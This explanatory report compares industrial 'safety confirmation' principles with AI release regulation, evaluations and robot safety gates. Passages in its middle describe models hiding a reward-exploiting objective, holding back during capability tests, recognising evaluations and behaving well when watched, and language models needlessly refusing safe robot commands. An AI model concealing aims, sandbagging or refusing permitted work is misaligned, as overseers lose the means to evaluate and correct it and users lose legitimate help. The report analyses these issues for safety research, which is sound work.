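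The US federal government has moved towards pre-release approval without a law that requires it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that security agencies were to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and that developers could ask whether an unreleased model fell within the scheme. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order expressly avoids authorising mandatory licensing, but argues that a benchmark for dangerous capabilities could support a mandatory system later.

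Within weeks the process looked less voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critique published by the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto system of compulsory approval. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

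CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers. This secrecy strengthens the James Madison Institute's objection, because outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company. The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute.

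Three bills in Congress would supply one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who would examine the model | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | The developer must have approval |
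| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government may block the model |

The MONITOR Act requires approval, so a model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing, whereas a regulator with only the power to block would have to act to stop the release. The MONITOR Act therefore has the same default as a safety-confirmation design, though whether its approvals would mean much depends on the evidence behind them. The SAFE AI Act would test models before internal use as well, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three remain proposals.

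### What the companies propose

The companies differ over how much they want to prove about safety before deployment. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would make it legally harder to block a dangerous release.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further a month later, at least in principle. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This combines the two approaches, since the developer may proceed freely up to a limit but needs positive evidence to cross it. Downes (2026),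 in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as "a fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies can move the limits whenever they like, but it would be much weaker if an outside body set the limits and judged the evidence.

The companies have accepted some outside scrutiny. On 3 December, they and the administration set deadlines under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes as nonbinding. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews have January deadlines.

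## How far does the comparison between machines and AI hold?

No published work in Japanese or English appears to apply *anzen kakunin-gata* to AI deployment by name, so this comparison is an analogy between two separate literatures. The analogy can apply to the release of a whole model or to a single act by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software or a machine.

| | Press | Release of a model | One act by an agent |
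|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous action | The slide comes down | The developer deploys the model | The agent deletes a file or moves a robot arm |
| Sensor | Light beam across the bed | Evaluation | Monitor that examines the command |
| Safety signal | Light arrives | Evidence that the risk is acceptably low | Permission for that command |
| Stop | The slide halts | The developer withholds or withdraws the model | The monitor blocks the command |

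The press's light-beam sensor checks the bed continuously. An AI model is usually evaluated before release, and the resulting permission to deploy it may last for months while people connect it to new tools and find new uses for it. Such an evaluation is more like inspecting a press at the start of a shift. A monitor that checks every command an agent issues is closer to the sensor.

### What a clean test result means

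Deploying an AI model because a capability evaluation found no dangerous abilities takes the same shortcut as running a machine because a sensor detected no hand. The model may lack those abilities, but the evaluation could also have missed them because the testers used poor prompts or left out a tool the model needed, or because the model held back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The test catches 80 of these, and the other 20 pass along with the 900 safe models. The share of dangerous models among those that pass is

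20 / (20 + 900) ≈ 2.2%

The test is worth having, since the share of dangerous models was 10% before. But if the test malfunctions and catches nothing, all 1,000 models pass, 10% of them are dangerous, and every developer gets the same clean result as if the test had worked.

Even a working test would have to miss very few dangerous models to meet the strictest thresholds proposed for affirmative safety. To bring the share of dangerous models down to 1 in 100,000, it could miss only about one dangerous model in 11,000. The real requirement might be looser, because the proposed thresholds limit the chance of a catastrophe and not every dangerous model would cause one. But a test that misses one dangerous model in five would still fall far short.

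### Planting a flaw to test the test

Sugimoto and Fukaya dealt with unreliable sensors by feeding them imitation fires and letting the machine run only while the sensor kept reacting. The equivalent for AI is to plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the evaluators find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to exploit errors in the automated system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model put chocolate in dishes where it did not belong. Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden aim investigated the model, and three found the aim. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, while the others could also examine its weights and training data.

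The experiment suggests that an outside evaluator's access to a model matters a great deal, though four teams and one planted aim are too few to give a reliable detection rate. Even larger experiments would struggle to show that evaluators rarely miss flaws. If evaluators found all 20 planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that they miss fewer than one in 11,000, they would have to find about 33,000 planted flaws in a row.

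The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones, just as a test pulse reveals a dirty lens only if it passes through the lens. Evaluators may reliably find aims that researchers deliberately trained into a model and still miss one that arose by accident.

### What no evaluation can yet confirm

An empty machine bed is a physical condition that a light beam can confirm, but no known measurement directly confirms that a model's aims are safe. Evaluators can observe good behaviour, but a model with bad aims might also behave well when it expects to be watched. Tools for examining a model's internal workings may eventually help. They helped some teams in the hidden-aim experiment, but finding one bad aim is easier than confirming that a model has none.

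Researchers have found that some models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, which a worker's hand cannot do.

This weakens the usual remedy of adding more tests. In the invented example, a second test that also caught 80% of dangerous models, independently of the first, would catch 16 of the 20 that the first missed. About 0.4% of the models that passed both would then be dangerous. But if those 20 passed because they recognised that they were being tested, they might recognise the second test too, and the share would stay at 2.2%.

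Stopping an AI model is also less dependable than stopping a machine. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access, although this does not undo what the model has already done. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people have copies that nobody can recall. In the formula for a machine's safety margin, the stopping time would be infinite. All confirmation of safety therefore has to come before publication and cover every later use. Tanaka's argument against systems that can do irreparable harm and have no guaranteed stop would rule out publishing the weights of any model capable of such harm.

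### What would each rule decide about a low-risk finding?

METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic shows how much the choice of rule matters. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

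A danger-detection rule would have let Anthropic continue, because METR had not found a high risk.

The outcome under a safety-confirmation rule would have depended on which condition had to be confirmed. If the condition was that the models' aims were safe, the rule would have required stopping, because the evidence could not rule out misalignment. If the condition was that the risk was low for any reason, a strict reading would still have required stopping. The principle requires a signal that cannot be on when conditions are unsafe, and METR's agreement did not meet that standard because METR doubted that it would have noticed unsafe conditions.

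Affirmative safety is more flexible because it accepts some remaining risk. It would still require a numerical estimate of that risk to compare with the regulator's threshold, so describing the risk as "low" would not be enough.

The stop might well have been unnecessary, since METR thought the risk was probably low. Limited capability is also a legitimate reason to think a system is safe, just as a press too weak to injure a hand needs no light beam. But AI developers are trying to make their models more capable, so this protection shrinks with each new model. Developers also rely largely on capability evaluations to establish that a model is too weak to be dangerous, which brings back the problem of the clean result.

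### Letting AI control a machine

The analogy is closer when AI controls a physical machine, because the hazardous action is again a movement and stopping is often safe. In *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) distinguish making an AI safe from using it safely, and argue that an AI controlling a hazardous system need not itself be safe. Sugimoto and Fukaya had taken much the same view of a machine's ordinary controller, and relied on a separate fail-safe gate.

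Fujiwara and colleagues (2017), Japanese robotics researchers, describe three roles for AI. It could be independent of the safety-related parts, form part of them, or take over a person's job. Keeping it independent preserves Sugimoto and Fukaya's arrangement, because the AI selects the machine's actions and conventional parts control whether the machine is allowed to carry them out.

Sato (2019), in *人工知能(AI)と安全* ("Artificial Intelligence and Safety"), recommends something similar when engineers cannot assure the AI itself. They should first make the system safe by other means, and then gather evidence about the AI from experience in use. Sato, who was working on the revision of IEC 61508, gives the example of a care robot. AI handles the robot's basic control, a second layer controls its speed, and a third stops it in an emergency. Sato's estimates run as follows:

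| Event | Estimated rate per hour |
|---|---|
| The basic control fails | 1.3 in a million |
| Speed control fails to correct it | 1.2 in 10 million |
| The emergency stop also fails, and a hazardous event occurs | 9.2 in 100 billion |

The last figure means about one hazardous event in 1.2 million years of continuous use. But it depends on the layer containing the AI failing only about once in 88 years, which would be hard to demonstrate for a system that learns. If the AI instead made a dangerous error every hour, and the other two layers let through the same proportion of errors as before, a hazardous event would occur about every 1.6 years. The outer layers help a great deal, but the AI's own reliability still matters.

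Sato's discussion of self-driving cars shows another limit. A collision-prevention system may fail, or it may meet a hazard it was not designed to handle. As long as such systems cover only a small share of hazards, most dangerous events will be of the second kind, and making the systems more reliable will not prevent them.

### Checkers that can block a command

Nobuyasu Kanekawa and colleagues at Hitachi proposed putting a safety check on the output of an AI controller. Kanekawa (2018) describes how the check can stop the controller or restrict its output, using fixed rules, past experience or both. The safe state depends on the machine. A train can cut its power and brake, while a car may have to slow down gently or hand control to the driver.

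Kanekawa calls stopping when the output was correct an "error of omission" and continuing when it was wrong an "error of commission". These match the needless stop and the false permission in Sugimoto's logic. Sugimoto forbade false permission, but Kanekawa recommends setting the check's threshold for each application by weighing the two errors against each other. Kanekawa thereby accepts that no check recognises every bad output.

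The 2018 paper is mainly about what to do when somebody discovers a security flaw in the controller. The system immediately makes its checks stricter and keeps them strict until engineers have repaired the flaw and verified the repair. It can narrow the range of permitted outputs or put several checkers in a row. If one checker breaks, another can still restrict the output, and checkers that use different logic are less likely to fail to detect the same problem. Kanekawa also has the system stop learning from experience during this period, so that it does not learn to classify the effects of an attack as normal.

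Kanekawa worked through six scenarios on paper. Three ended in a hazardous event without the stricter checks, and none did with them. This result follows largely from the assumption that the stricter checks catch everything, and Kanekawa left measuring their real coverage to later work. Additional checkers make false permission less likely through redundancy, but they do not ensure that a broken checker stops the machine.

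A more recent checker examines commands before a robot starts to act on them. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built a system called SafeGate for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model first lists the hazards in a command. It considers the task itself, then the surroundings, then the person whom the robot is serving. Next, the system matches each hazard to a template written by people, which states the conditions that would prevent it. Fixed rules then decide:

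- If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, SafeGate rejects the command.
- If a hazard has no template, or critical information is missing, SafeGate asks a person.
- If none of the rules finds a problem, SafeGate authorises the command.

After authorisation, SafeGate checks the robot's plan against the conditions in the templates and monitors those conditions while the robot works. If the robot violates a condition, the monitor halts it and blocks all further actions.

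Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models acting alone and two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, on 230 commands. The commands were safe, unsafe, or too ambiguous to carry out without asking a question.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
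| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate blocked all 100 unsafe commands, including those that the earlier safety systems wrongly allowed, and avoided most of the language models' needless refusals. With only 100 unsafe commands tested, the true rate at which it allows them could still be as high as about 3%. In 30 simulated hazardous scenarios, SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. Trials on a real robot gave only qualitative results.

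SafeGate's weak point was ambiguous commands. It should have asked for clarification, but did so for little more than a quarter of them. GPT-4o on its own asked far more often, but it also questioned nearly half of the safe commands.

SafeGate fails towards stopping when the language model detects a hazard that has no template, or detects that something important is unknown. But if the model misses a hazard, no rule applies and SafeGate authorises the command. Its first step is therefore a danger detector, even though some later steps confirm conditions. A stricter gate would authorise only actions that somebody had already confirmed safe in the robot's present surroundings, and it would refuse many more harmless requests.

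Overlooked hazards are a serious worry in homes and kitchens. A workshop group on AI quality reported in AIST's *フィジカルAIの品質管理* ("Quality Management of Physical AI", 2026) that nobody had yet listed the hazards of AI that does physical work around people. It gave the example of a plate, which is harmless until it breaks and leaves sharp edges. The group advised identifying the tasks for which a robot can be made safe and building it only for those.

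### What Japan's robotics guide asks for

In July 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, a guide to evaluating robots that use AI and share space with people. It draws on experiments with robots that carry food in cafés and remotely supervised robots that deliver parcels. Following the machinery standards, it calls for the safety-related parts to be independent of everything else. It also adopts Fujiwara and colleagues' scheme for deciding where the AI belongs.

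Several of the checks suggested in the guide amount to safety confirmation, though not under that name. Before handing over an object, a robot should confirm that the other person is ready. When it is unsure what it has recognised, it should hold back its next action, suggest an alternative or call for a person. In one accident cited in the guide, a robot at a distribution centre for farm produce mistook a man for a box and crushed him. A rule that the robot must stop when it detects a person would not have helped, because it had not recognised that a person was there.

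Other parts of the guide are closer to danger detection. Under the guide, a robot should slow down and stop as it gets near someone, but this protects people only if its sensors detect them. One of the physical risks the guide lists is that a camera or laser sensor fails and leaves the stop function inactive. To be safe in that case, the robot would need to stop whenever it lost the sensor's signal. Following the guide does not guarantee that it will, because the institute lets the criteria for passing each check depend on the robot and its use.

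The institute also considers stopping a possible hazard. A robot that stops in front of an emergency exit blocks people's escape, and one that stops too often tempts people to step in and move it. If a robot keeps asking for human help, its supervisors may start to approve its requests without thinking. The guide therefore suggests checking where a robot stops and under what conditions it may restart. In the guide's example, a delivery robot whose path is blocked pauses, asks people nearby for help, and then calls a remote operator.

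AI that replaces a human driver is harder to fit into this scheme. Conventional safety engineering can ensure that a car responds to its steering wheel and brakes, but the AI decides how to use them. The institute thinks developers have little choice but to make the AI itself more reliable and compare its driving with that of people. An AI agent doing office work poses a similar problem. A separate checker can stop it from deleting files or spending more than a set amount, but no sensor can confirm that the advice in an email is harmless.
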